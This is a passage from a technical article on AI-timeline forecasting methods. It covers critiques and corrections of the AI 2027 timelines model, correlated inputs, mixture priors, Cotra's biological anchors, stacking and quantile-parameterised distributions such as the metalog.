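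The accelerating curve also makes the other horizon inputs much less important. Going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes 16.3 doublings. With T at 4.5 months, that is 73 months of exponential growth but only 37 months on the accelerating curve. Lifland's interval for the horizon required for a superhuman coder spans a factor of 14,400, which spreads the arrival date over 62 months under exponential growth but only 13 on the accelerating curve. The width of the input interval is therefore a poor guide to how much uncertainty about the required horizon affects the forecast.

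### Objections to the inputs and to the equations

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal worked through the model's code and objected to both the inputs and how the equations used them.

One of titotal's complaints was that the starting horizon had no uncertainty, although METR's own plot shows error bars. The complaint is fair, but the effect is small. Doubling the starting horizon shortens the timeline by 4.5 months under exponential growth and by less than one month on the accelerating curve. The critique is more damaging on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Reaching a 10-year horizon takes 51 months if that figure is 5% and 28 months if it is 15%, yet the model treated 10% as certain and the write-up did not explain why.

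The sharpest criticism titotal made of an input concerned the model's preferred version. This version starts from the date when AI systems reach a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds the time to cross several further gaps in ability. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation drew the date from ranges they had set by judgement. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the logistic fit gave early 2026 to early 2027. The write-up included both the fit and the ranges, but a reader could easily have thought the fit supplied the dates.

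The model's accelerating growth curve reaches infinity in finite time, which was titotal's main objection to the equations. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the forecast still peaked in mid-2026, with a median of 2035. The cut adds about 36 doublings, which take 13 years under exponential growth but only 8 months on the accelerating curve. Lifland replied in an update to the model that anyone who lowers the starting horizon so far should also lower the probability of accelerating growth, because the arguments for acceleration are stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable, but it means that two inputs the original model treated separately should depend on each other.

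Even under the "exponential" option, the horizon grew faster than exponentially in calendar time, because AI sped up AI research in every run. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

titotal fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each to METR's data. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a few months. Widening the input distributions of one curve cannot represent that disagreement.

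### What the authors conceded and what they defend

Lifland updated the model in May 2025, partly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. Later that year, he and his colleagues answered titotal at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes.

The most important mistake was in the formula for research speed-ups between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. Suppose AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.1 now and by 8.5 at the end. Halfway there, the authors meant the multiplier to be

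1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1) = 1.87,

which interpolates the gain over a pace of 1. The code interpolated the whole multiplier and got 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) = 3.06. Correcting it moved the median date by about nine months.

The table sorts the main changes to the simpler version by whether they concern an equation or an input. The effects come from Lifland and Jurkovic's updated write-up, except for the effect of the correction.

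| Change | Kind | Effect on Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | equation | 13 months later |
| Correct formula for research speed-ups | equation | 9 months later |
| Acceleration may begin only at longer horizons | equation | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | input | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about how much doublings shorten | input | 1 month later |
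| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | input | 1 month earlier |

The effects don't add up exactly, but together they moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Nearly all of the shift came from correcting the equations. Sampling the original inputs a million times would not have revealed the errors, because every run used the same equations. Uncertainty about the shortening matters more than its one-month effect on the median suggests, because values above and below 10% move the date in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

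The authors also withdrew an argument that acceleration was supported by shrinking delays between training and release, which, as titotal pointed out, make progress look faster than it is. Lifland agreed that a graph his colleagues had circulated as the model's prediction did not represent its typical runs. The authors accepted that many curves fit the data, and that their thinking about acceleration had been underdeveloped when they published.

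They maintained their position on acceleration itself. Lifland now thinks he should have given it a probability above 45%. One reason is the argument that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so their horizon must become infinite. He also argues that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that has mastered thousand-year tasks should need little more skill to handle two-thousand-year ones.

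The argument from infinite horizons depends on how the horizon is defined. METR measures absolute success rather than success relative to people, and the original write-up conceded that a horizon measured this way might never become infinite. A post on AI Futures Project's blog also argues that an AI coder doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software does 10 years of it, so an AI system that reliably completes 10-year tasks is already superhuman. Even if both of Lifland's arguments are right, they only support acceleration at some point, and neither implies 10% per doubling or a start at 15 minutes.

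After the authors fixed the formula, the accelerating curve matched past horizons much better in the backward test, while the exponential curve matched them worse. They admitted that this was luck, since they had not run the test before publishing. They defended publishing such a model by arguing that intuition combined with a flawed model is better than intuition alone. This is a good reason to build the model, but it does not show that the width of its output is right.

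### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced both versions with the AI Futures Model, which represents computing power, research staff and the automation of research in more detail. The project says its modelling changes moved its median forecast for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than new data did.

Lifland's breakdown sets every input to its median. The old model, with accelerating growth, gives a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one gives December 2031. About two years of this five-year difference come from a smaller effect of automation before a superhuman coder arrives, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns. Slower projected growth in computing and staff adds about a year, and including the computing power needed for experiments, in addition to labour, adds about another. Revised inputs account for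 the remaining year, including 0.6 years because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's old median predicted.

The new model takes acceleration as an input, a number for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. This lets the simulation cover a continuous range of curvatures in the trend, but its forecast still depends heavily on that number. Thomas Kwa warns in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing it could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

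Kwa's model leaves out time horizons for this reason and has 8 parameters, compared with 33. It assumes that the share of AI research that AI can automate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Its median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032, close to the date Lifland then gave for the Automated Coder. This agreement is only limited reassurance about the equations, because Kwa took his inputs partly from other timelines models and from asking around.

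Changing only a model's inputs can shift its forecast by years. In the preferred version of the AI 2027 model, Lifland's inputs gave a median of 2028, while those of professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave 2032. An earlier simulation by Davidson, whose results appear in *Monte Carlo analysis*, draws its inputs from his own beliefs, including a median estimate that training AGI with 2022 algorithms would take 10^36 computing operations. With his settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. According to AI Futures Project, entering newer data on computing and algorithms moves that prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

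Neither Lifland nor Daniel Kokotajlo adopted the new model's output unchanged. Lifland adjusted it by hand, which produced his lopsided December forecast. He had also moved the previous model's forecast later, from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had when the bugs were found. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened both ends, giving about a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050.

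Events in 2026 led both forecasters to move their medians for the Automated Coder earlier. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, whereas AI Futures Project had previously given it as late 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, down from an adjusted median of mid-2032. Both moved partly because they had cut their estimates of the current doubling time. Lifland's later view was closer to the model's own median of late 2030 than to his adjusted one, so an allowance for unknown errors can also shift a forecast in the wrong direction.

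### Inputs that move together

If a simulation draws two inputs independently, the chance that both land in their slowest 10% is 1%. If a common cause slows both, such as AI systems learning badly from sparse feedback, the true chance could be several times higher.

Lifland and Jurkovic correlated the gaps between RE-Bench and a superhuman coder. For each run, they drew a set of numbers from a multivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, converted each number to a percentile, and took the value at that percentile of the corresponding gap's lognormal distribution. This method, called a *Gaussian copula*, correlates the gaps without changing their individual distributions. At that correlation, the chance that two gaps both fall in their slowest 10% is 4.7%.

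Six of Lifland's gaps have lognormally distributed sizes. The narrowest 80% interval is 0.5 to 4 months, for handling several projects at once, and the widest is 1 to 48 months, for becoming fast and cheap enough. The table gives approximate results for the total of the six gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| | Independent | Correlation 0.7 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the total is under 4.3 months | below 0.2% | 5% | 10% |
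| Median total | 40 months | 30 months | 25 months |
| Chance that the total is over 400 months | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |

Independent draws nearly eliminate fast outcomes, because the total is small only if all six gaps are small. They affect slow outcomes less, because one very large gap is enough to make the total large. The chance of a total above 150 months is roughly 10% in all three columns. An analyst who ignored the correlation would make early arrival look far too unlikely and put the median about 10 months too late.

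When a model multiplies uncertain inputs, treating them as independent makes very short and very long waits less likely than if the inputs were positively correlated. Suppose a wait is the number of doublings times the months per doubling, and each factor is lognormal with an 80% interval from half its median to twice its median. The chance of waiting more than four times the median wait is 3.5% if the factors are independent, 8% if their correlation is 0.7, and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. The chances of waiting less than a quarter of the median are the same.

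A Gaussian copula still makes the gaps less dependent on each other in the extremes. With a correlation of 0.7, if one gap is in its slowest 10%, there is a 47% chance that a second is too. For the slowest 1%, the chance is 27%. A fundamental obstacle to AI progress would presumably slow everything at once, so the correlation may be too weak in the runs where it matters most for the late tail.

Drawing inputs independently can also make a forecast too wide. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters N and its training data. One term is A × N^(−α), where A has a normal distribution with mean 306 and standard deviation 25, and α has one with mean 0.34 and standard deviation 0.05. For a model with a billion parameters, the term is 0.27 when A and α are at their means. It falls to 0.09 if α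 is one standard deviation higher and rises to 0.75 if α is one standard deviation lower. Researchers have measured the errors of such models far more precisely than this range. In a fit to real data, a higher α goes with a higher A, so independent draws would include many pairs that contradict the measurements.

Kwa gave the eight inputs of METR's simpler model independent triangular distributions. A triangular distribution rises linearly to a peak and then falls linearly to zero, so it gives no probability to values outside its limits. Kwa finds that dates after 2036 would require both slow automation and strongly diminishing returns to software research. If the triangles are symmetric, the slowness parameter has about a 10% chance of exceeding 3.6, and the parameter for diminishing returns has about a 4% chance of exceeding 0.9. Both happen in only 0.4% of draws if the parameters are independent,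 but in up to 4% if they are closely linked. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it, but the choice of bounded, independent inputs already makes many later dates impossible or very rare.

In the AI Futures Model, some dependence comes from the equations, because an input that makes automation more powerful both brings full coding automation forward and speeds up what follows. AI Futures Project also added a correlation between how fast AI systems improve at coding and how fast they improve at research judgement. In 17% of all runs, and about 35% of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, better research judgement alone makes AI speed up its own improvement at least as sharply as the AI 2027 model assumed.

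Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival of full automation and fast subsequent progress go together. If full automation takes decades, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, and progress afterwards could be extremely fast. The correlation would then have the opposite sign at long waits, which a single correlation coefficient cannot represent.

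## Can a mixture of curves express doubt about the model itself?

A forecaster who can't decide between two accounts of AI progress can draw a curve for each and average them, giving more weight to the account she finds likelier. This weighted average of distributions is called a *mixture*. Lifland used one when he split his probability for AI 2027 between three growth curves. Mixtures can take almost any shape and are easy to update, but how well they express doubt about the model depends on how well the forecaster chose the accounts and their weights.

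### Any prior from simple pieces

A single conjugate prior has a restricted shape. A beta prior can't have two separate peaks between 0 and 1, for example, so it doesn't suit someone who thinks the yearly chance of AGI is either about 10% or about 1%. Dalal and Hall (1983) and Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1985) proved that, for the usual data models, a mixture of finitely many conjugate priors can approximate any prior as closely as the analyst likes.

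The mixture is simple to build for a chance between 0 and 1. The analyst picks a whole number n and, for each k from 0 to n, takes a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, weighted in proportion to the density of the expert's prior at k/n. As n grows, the beta curves get narrower and their weighted sum approaches her prior, if that prior is continuous. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) states the same result for the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to more than two outcomes.

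The approximation guaranteed by the theorem may need many components. With n beta curves in this construction, each curve near the middle of the range has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), so resolving detail of one percentage point takes about 2,500 curves. A smooth prior needs far fewer if the analyst chooses them well. A mixture that fits closely overall can still have errors in the tail. *adabay* (2026), which describes software for designing clinical trials with such mixtures, warns that small errors in tail probabilities can change how a design performs.

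### Ten years without arrival

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the rule for updating a mixture. Each component updates by its own conjugate rule, as if the others did not exist. The weights then change according to

new weight of k ∝ old weight of k × m_k,

where m_k is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that component k gave to the data in advance. The analyst rescales the new weights so that they add up to 100%.

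Suppose a milestone arrives at a constant but unknown yearly rate. With a gamma prior on the rate, with shape a and inverse scale b, the chance of waiting longer than t years is (b/(b+t))^a. A forecaster gives equal weight to a "soon" component with a = 4 and b = 20, and a "late" component with a = 1 and b = 100. Ten years then pass without the milestone.

| | Soon | Late | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
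| Weight at the start | 50% | 50% | |
| Chance of arrival in the first ten years | 80% | 9% | 45% |
| Parameters after ten years | a = 4, b = 30 | a = 1, b = 110 | |
| Weight after ten years | 18% | 82% | |
| Chance of arrival in the next ten years | 68% | 8% | 19% |

Ten empty years had a 20% chance under the soon component and a 91% chance under the late one, so the late component ends up with more than four times the weight of the soon one. This change in the weights accounts for most of the fall from 45% to 19% in the chance for the next ten years. If the weights had stayed equal, that chance would have been 38%.

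Davidson used this reasoning against Laplace's rule in *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. He argues that anyone who initially split their weight between Laplace's rule and more conservative rules would by now give Laplace's rule extremely little. If Laplace's rule and a rule with his central first-trial probability of 1/300 start with equal weight in 1956, Laplace's rule has less than 2% of the weight by 2020.

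All the components in these examples share one model, a constant chance of success, and differ only in their beliefs about that chance. However many components the analyst adds, the mixture remains a prior on a constant rate, so its hazard can't rise. The theorem that mixtures can approximate any prior applies within a single model. A mixture covers doubt about the model only if its components use different models, as when Davidson gives some weight to counting calendar years and some to counting research or computing. The update rule is the same, because a marginal likelihood is a probability of the data whichever model it comes from.

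### Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known mixture in AI forecasting comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. The report forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. She could not answer the first question directly, so she made six guesses based on the human brain and its evolution. Her weights and medians below come from Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking bioanchors*.

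| Hypothesis | What training would take | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
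| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than every anchor suggests | not given | 10% |

Each hypothesis is a distribution spread around its median. For the three horizon hypotheses, Cotra spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the feedback time. She also adjusted the lifetime hypothesis for evidence from machine learning. Its raw median of about 10^27 would have implied a substantial chance that systems using about as much computation as the game-playing program AlphaStar were already transformative. They weren't, so she raised the median tenfold and gave the hypothesis little weight. This is an informal version of the update above, in which a component loses weight for a bad prediction.

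In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra combined the mixture with her forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms. This gave about an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 and called the numbers "very much in flux".

The median is only weakly sensitive to the weights. If we place each hypothesis at its own median, 30% of the weight lies below the medium horizon and 40% above it, so the mixture's median falls in the medium-horizon hypothesis. It would stay there even if all the weight on evolution moved to the lifetime hypothesis. Moving a little over 10 points from the medium horizon to the long one would move the median out of the medium-horizon hypothesis and raise the required computation about 330-fold. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's explainer, affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms,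 grows about 2.5-fold a year as long as spending keeps doubling every two years, so the increase would delay the median by between six and seven years. The early probabilities are more sensitive to the weights, because much of the 8% for 2030 must come from the two hypotheses that require the least computation.

Other inputs had more influence. Hadshar reports that replacing some of them with superforecasters' estimates, while keeping Cotra's distribution for the required computation, lowers the chance by 2050 from about 47% to 20% and the chance by 2100 from 78% to 61%.

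The 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the estimate. It attributes the late forecast mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. Including hardware and spending, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years that is a difference of about 230 times, nearly as large as the gap between the medium and long horizons. Cotra had expressed her doubt about the required computation in seven components, but treated the pace of algorithmic progress as a known number, so all seven shared the same error and mixing them couldn't protect the forecast from it.

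Cotra has since moved to earlier dates. In 2022 she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. This was partly because she lowered the bar and now thought automating most of AI research would be enough. She also put significant weight on a hypothesis she had not previously listed separately, that just scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would suffice. Updating the weights on her old hypotheses could not have added this one. In March 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she gave about a 10% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of that year. She thought this was a lot more likely within three to five years, but gave no new median for transformative AI.

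### Averaging or multiplying

David Roodman, who reviewed Cotra's draft, objected to averaging the hypotheses. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes his argument that the anchors all measure one quantity, so a Bayesian should multiply their densities and rescale the result. He noted that the product of two normal curves that hardly overlap can land between them, as happened when the normal prior was combined with METR's data. If the lifetime and evolution hypotheses had normal curves of equal width on the logarithmic scale, their product would centre on 3 × 10^34, where neither puts much probability, while their average would keep both peaks.

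Commenters replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses. The first transformative system can't need both a short and a long horizon, so multiplying those two curves makes no sense. One commenter read Cotra's method as Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is true. Averaging is right if the anchors are rivals, but another commenter pointed out that Cotra treats the evolution figure as a soft upper bound, since human designers should be more efficient than evolution. If the figure is a bound rather than a rival estimate, giving 10% weight to a requirement near 10^41 makes the forecast too late.

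The difference matters when analysts combine whole reports. Epoch AI found Cotra's model the most compelling of those based on how AI works and rated Davidson's the best of those based on historical patterns, but Cotra's median was 2052 and Davidson's was after 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022) fitted lognormals to both reports and to ESPAI's 2016 survey, then combined the three curves by averaging and by a method equivalent to multiplying. Averaging gave 19% by 2036, 39% by 2060 and 74% by 2100. The other method gave 8%, 27% and 77%. Its 2036 figure is as low as that of the most sceptical source, because multiplying narrows the curve and removes the early tail that the other two supported.

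Grilo and Holm also weighted each curve in their average by how narrow it was, which gave Cotra 65%, the survey 30% and Davidson 5%. Giving narrower curves more weight makes sense when the curves are independent measurements, but a model isn't more likely to be true because its forecast is less uncertain.

### A component for non-arrival

A forecaster who thinks a milestone may not arrive doesn't have to stretch the tail of her curve. She can set aside a probability w for "not within the period asked about". The chance of arrival by date t within the period is then

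F(t) = (1 − w) × G(t),

where G is her curve on the assumption that the milestone does arrive in time. This separates a belief that AGI is slow from a belief that it isn't coming, and an analyst no longer has to record "never" as 100 million years. The component covers whatever lies outside the period, so with a limit of 2100 it includes AGI in 2101 as well as AGI being impossible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report on its LEAP panel used two questions of this kind. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's date for a 50% chance is 2050. Together the answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so it would be a mistake to report 2050 as the panel's median date for AGI. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, which must be after 2050. If 2050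 passes without AGI, the weight on AGI not arriving before 2100 rises from 20% to a third.

The 40% is only approximate, because the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians. Suppose three panellists give 95%, 80% and 40% for AGI before 2100, and conditional chances of 80%, 20% and 50% for 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel, but the panellists' overall chances for 2050 are 76%, 16% and 20%, with a median of 20%. Reordering the conditional chances to 50%, 80% and 20% raises that median to 48%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panellist's own answers before taking the median.

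A non-arrival component also gains weight whenever the other components put too much probability on early dates. This is why using Laplace's rule left Davidson's imagined forecaster almost sure that AGI is impossible.

### When the data can't move the weights

The starting weights are guesses, and forecasters sometimes adjust them to account for things the model leaves out. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changes Cotra's weights to allow for wars, pandemics and unknown problems, and therefore calls the exact weights "not that meaningful". The final curve may still fairly represent the author's belief. But forecasters can no longer properly update the weights on new evidence about, say, feedback times, because the weights now also reflect the chance of a war. A separate component for disruption would have avoided this problem.

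Data can correct bad initial weights on the models only if the models predict different data. Suppose a forecaster is split equally between a trend in which every doubling of the time horizon takes 4 months and one in which the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Her measurements of elapsed time have a standard deviation of two months. The first two doublings should take 8 months under the constant trend and 7.6 under the accelerating one. Even if she measures exactly 7.6, the weight on the accelerating trend rises only to 50.5%. Five doublings should take 20 months or 16.4, and a measurement of 16.4 would raise that weight to 84%. Until then, her forecast for distant dates depends on her initial weights. A mixture of the four trends that Moss fitted to METR's results has the same problem, because they match the past about equally well.

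The width of a model's prior can change its weight in ways the forecaster never intended. A marginal likelihood averages a model's fit over its whole prior, including parameter values that fit badly. Suppose the accelerating model has a parameter for how much doublings shorten, and the data determine it fairly precisely. If the analyst makes the prior on that parameter ten times wider, the model's marginal likelihood falls by a factor of about ten, and so do its odds relative to the linear trend, even though its best-fitting curve hardly changes. An analyst who picks a wide prior to seem open-minded may therefore be lowering the weight on acceleration.

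### When every model on the list is wrong

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the listed models is true. If none is, the weights still tend to settle on a single model as data accumulate, usually the least bad one.

*Stacking* is a method for this situation. It treats the weights as settings to tune, and chooses those with which the combined forecast would have done best on data left out of the fitting:

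maximise Σ_i ln( Σ_k w_k × p_k(y_i) ),

where p_k(y_i) is the probability that model k gave to result i when fitted without it.

Suppose two models have no parameters to fit. One gives an AI system a 30% chance of passing any task of a certain kind, and the other gives it 80%. The system passes 60 tasks out of 100. Both models are wrong, but the second fits these results about 6,000 times better, so model averaging, starting from equal weights, gives the second model a weight of 99.98% and forecasts an 80% chance of passing the next task. Stacking gives the second model a weight of 60% and forecasts 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, which matches the observed pass rate.

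Stacking averages the models' forecasts, so its forecast can't lie outside their range. If the system had passed 90 tasks, stacking could at best put all the weight on the second model and forecast 80%. It also needs many results to score the models against, whereas AGI arrives at most once. An analyst can stack models on time horizons or benchmark scores instead, but weights that work well six months ahead may be poor for 2040. If the models gave past results nearly the same probabilities, those results provide little basis for weighting one model over another. A stacking weight of 60% also doesn't mean that the model has a 60% chance of being true.

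Neither method removes the need for judgement when forecasting arrival dates. Keeping some weight on "none of these", as Cotra did, is a reasonable precaution, but the forecaster still has to decide what that component predicts.

### Five parameters and three answers

A mixture of two lognormals has five parameters: two medians, two spreads and a weight. Most experts give three quantiles, so many different mixtures fit their answers exactly. Here are two for Lifland's example forecast. Both give 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

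| | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the soon component | 60% | 85% |
| Median of the soon component | 2029 | 2031 |
| Median of the late component | 2056 | 2090 |
| Chance by the start of 2040 | 66% | 71% |
| Chance of arrival after 2225 | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| Weight on soon if nothing arrives by 2036 | 14% | 60% |

The mixtures give nearly the same forecast for 2040, but they would update differently. After ten years without an Automated Coder, someone using A would have mostly given up on the account in which it arrives soon, while someone using B would still favour that account. Lifland's three dates aren't enough to show which mixture is closer to his view, so it would be wrong to read either weight as his confidence in fast progress.

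An analyst who wants the weights to reflect the expert's beliefs has to ask about them. The analyst might ask how likely it is that present methods are enough to reach the capability, then ask for a 50% and a 90% date assuming they are, and the same two dates assuming they aren't. That takes five answers instead of three, and each concerns a situation the expert can picture. The analyst can then check the mixture's median against an overall median that the expert gives separately.

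## Do flexible and nonparametric curves represent experts better?

Many mixtures fit three answers. An analyst who doesn't want to choose among them can use a curve whose parameters are those answers. Several such curves pass exactly through Lifland's dates for the Automated Coder. They agree closely between his dates but differ widely after 2085.

### Curves built from the expert's own numbers

Keelin and Powley introduced this class of curves in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* (2011). Decision analysts often drew a curve through an expert's quantiles by hand and then replaced it with a few discrete values, which cut off the tails. One common method puts 30% of the probability on the 10% quantile, 40% on the median and 30% on the 90% quantile. For Lifland's forecast, that gives a mean wait of 21 years and no chance of arrival after 2085, although he gave that a 10% chance.

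The new curves start from the *quantile function* Q(u), which gives the quantile for each probability u. Lifland's answers, in years from the start of 2026, are Q(0.1) = 1.5, Q(0.5) = 6.5 and Q(0.9) = 59. Keelin's *metalog*, published in 2016, modifies the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. The logistic has the quantile function μ + s × L(u), where L(u) = ln(u/(1−u)). Keelin let the centre μ and the spread s change with u. With three terms, this gives

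Q(u) = a₁ + a₂ × L(u) + a₃ × (u − 0.5) × L(u).

Here a₁ is the median, a₂ sets the spread and a₃ the skew. The formula is linear in all three, so an analyst who has 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles can solve for them by hand:

a₂ = (Q(0.9) − Q(0.1)) / 4.394

a₃ = (Q(0.9) + Q(0.1) − 2 × Q(0.5)) / 1.758.

The result is a valid distribution only if Q rises throughout. The slope of Q has the same sign as

a₂ + a₃ × [(u − 0.5) + u(1−u) × L(u)],

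and the expression in square brackets always lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The metalog is therefore feasible if a₂ is positive and a₃ is less than 1.667 times as large as a₂, ignoring its sign. For these three quantiles, the longer of the two gaps around the median must be less than five times the shorter.

Lifland's gaps of 5 and 52.5 years are too unequal for a metalog in years, which would put his 5% quantile at 3.8 years, later than his 10% quantile. The usual remedy for a quantity that can't be negative is to fit the metalog to its logarithm. The ratio of the gaps is then the skew ratio R, and this *log-metalog* can match any forecast with an R between 0.2 and 5. That includes Lifland's, whose R is 1.5, and the forecast of 10, 20 and 25 years that neither the generalised gamma nor the Singh–Maddala could match.

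### Four exact fits to one forecast

With a₁ = 1.872, a₂ = 0.836 and a₃ = 0.421, the log-metalog passes through all three of Lifland's dates. It also puts the 95% quantile at 133 years and the 99% quantile at 780 years (about 2805), neither of which Lifland stated.

Hadlock and Bickel designed another exact fit, in *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* (2017), because best-fitting standard curves often miss the expert's numbers. The analyst supplies a lower bound, here zero, and the curve then matches any three quantiles placed symmetrically around the median, such as the 10%, 50% and 90%. Adamczewski wrote in 2024 that he knew of no three-parameter family that could do this. For Lifland's dates, the formula is

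t = 1.5 × exp(1.946 × sinh(asinh(0.588 × z) + 0.696)),

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, asinh is its inverse, and z is the standard normal quantile for the probability in question. At the median, z is zero and t is 6.5 years.

The table compares these two curves with the two exact fits from the earlier discussion of three-parameter families. One of those fits, the lognormal with a shifted start, is also a quantile-parameterised distribution. Roger Myerson proposed it in 2005, according to a review of these distributions, *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin, 2025).

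| Curve | Arrival by the end of 2026 | Arrival by the start of 2040 | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | Wait of over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted lognormal | 0.2% | 68% | 114 years | 396 years | 0.2% |
| Johnson | 4% | 69% | 122 years | 504 years | 0.4% |
| Log-metalog | 5% | 70% | 133 years | 780 years | 0.8% |
| Singh–Maddala | 5% | 70% | 146 years | 1,180 years | 1.1% |

The choice of curve hardly matters between Lifland's dates. If ten years pass without an Automated Coder, the new median falls between 2051 and 2053 under all four curves. The 99% quantile, which lies beyond his last date, varies by a factor of three. The mean varies even more because it depends mostly on the choice of tail. The Johnson curve has a lognormal-type tail and a mean wait of 38 years, while the log-metalog has a power-law tail and an infinite mean.

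### A fourth answer

Perepolkin and colleagues list the distributions roughly by how heavy their tails are. They suggest that an analyst who doubts the fitted tail ask the expert for one more quantile, outside the original three. If the answer lies further out than the fitted curve implies, the analyst moves to the next heavier-tailed distribution on the list. It may not match the extra answer exactly, but it will probably come closer.

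To match the extra answer exactly, the analyst can add a term, a₄ × (u − 0.5), to the metalog. Suppose Lifland had put his 99% date 300 years away instead of the 780 that the three-term curve implies. The four-term curve would match all four answers, but its chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2026 would be 1.6%, down from 5.3% with three terms. The chance falls because the new term acts over the whole range, so pulling in the late tail also pulls in the early one. If Lifland had said 200 years, no valid four-term log-metalog would match his answers, because with his other three dates the 99% date must be at least 237 years away.

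According to Perepolkin and colleagues, a metalog with 10 to 15 terms can approximate almost any shape, but the feasibility conditions become more complex as terms are added. An analyst may then still have to approximate some answers. Given the problem with the early tail, the analyst could ask for extra quantiles in pairs, such as the 1% and 99% dates.

### A band of possible curves

All the methods above produce a single curve and no measure of how many others would have fitted. Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan published a nonparametric method in 2007 that treats the expert's density as something the analyst is uncertain about. It works as follows:

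1. The analyst chooses a centre curve g, usually normal, as a first guess at the expert's density f.
2. He describes his uncertainty about f with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole curves in which the heights at any set of points are jointly normal. Heights at nearby points are closely correlated, so the curves are smooth.
3. He conditions on her answers. Each answer is an area under f, and areas and heights are jointly normal, so an exact formula gives his updated mean and variance at every point.
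4. He draws many curves from the result and drops any that go below zero. The rest form a band of densities she might hold.

In the second step, the covariance between the heights at x and y is

σ² × g(x) × g(y) × exp(−(x − y)² / (2b)),

where σ controls how far f may stray from g, and b how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The analyst is unsure of σ, b and the centre and width of g, so he gives them priors too and averages over them by simulation.

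For example, suppose the centre curve puts 30% of the probability in some period, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. In one year within that period, the density is 5% a year with a standard deviation of 2 points, and its correlation with the period's total is 0.8. If the expert says 38%, one standard deviation higher than the analyst expected, the analyst's estimate of the density in that year rises by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points to 6.6% a year, and its standard deviation falls to 1.2 points. Oakley and O'Hagan also let the analyst treat the expert's stated probabilities as imprecise, so the curves need only come close to matching them.

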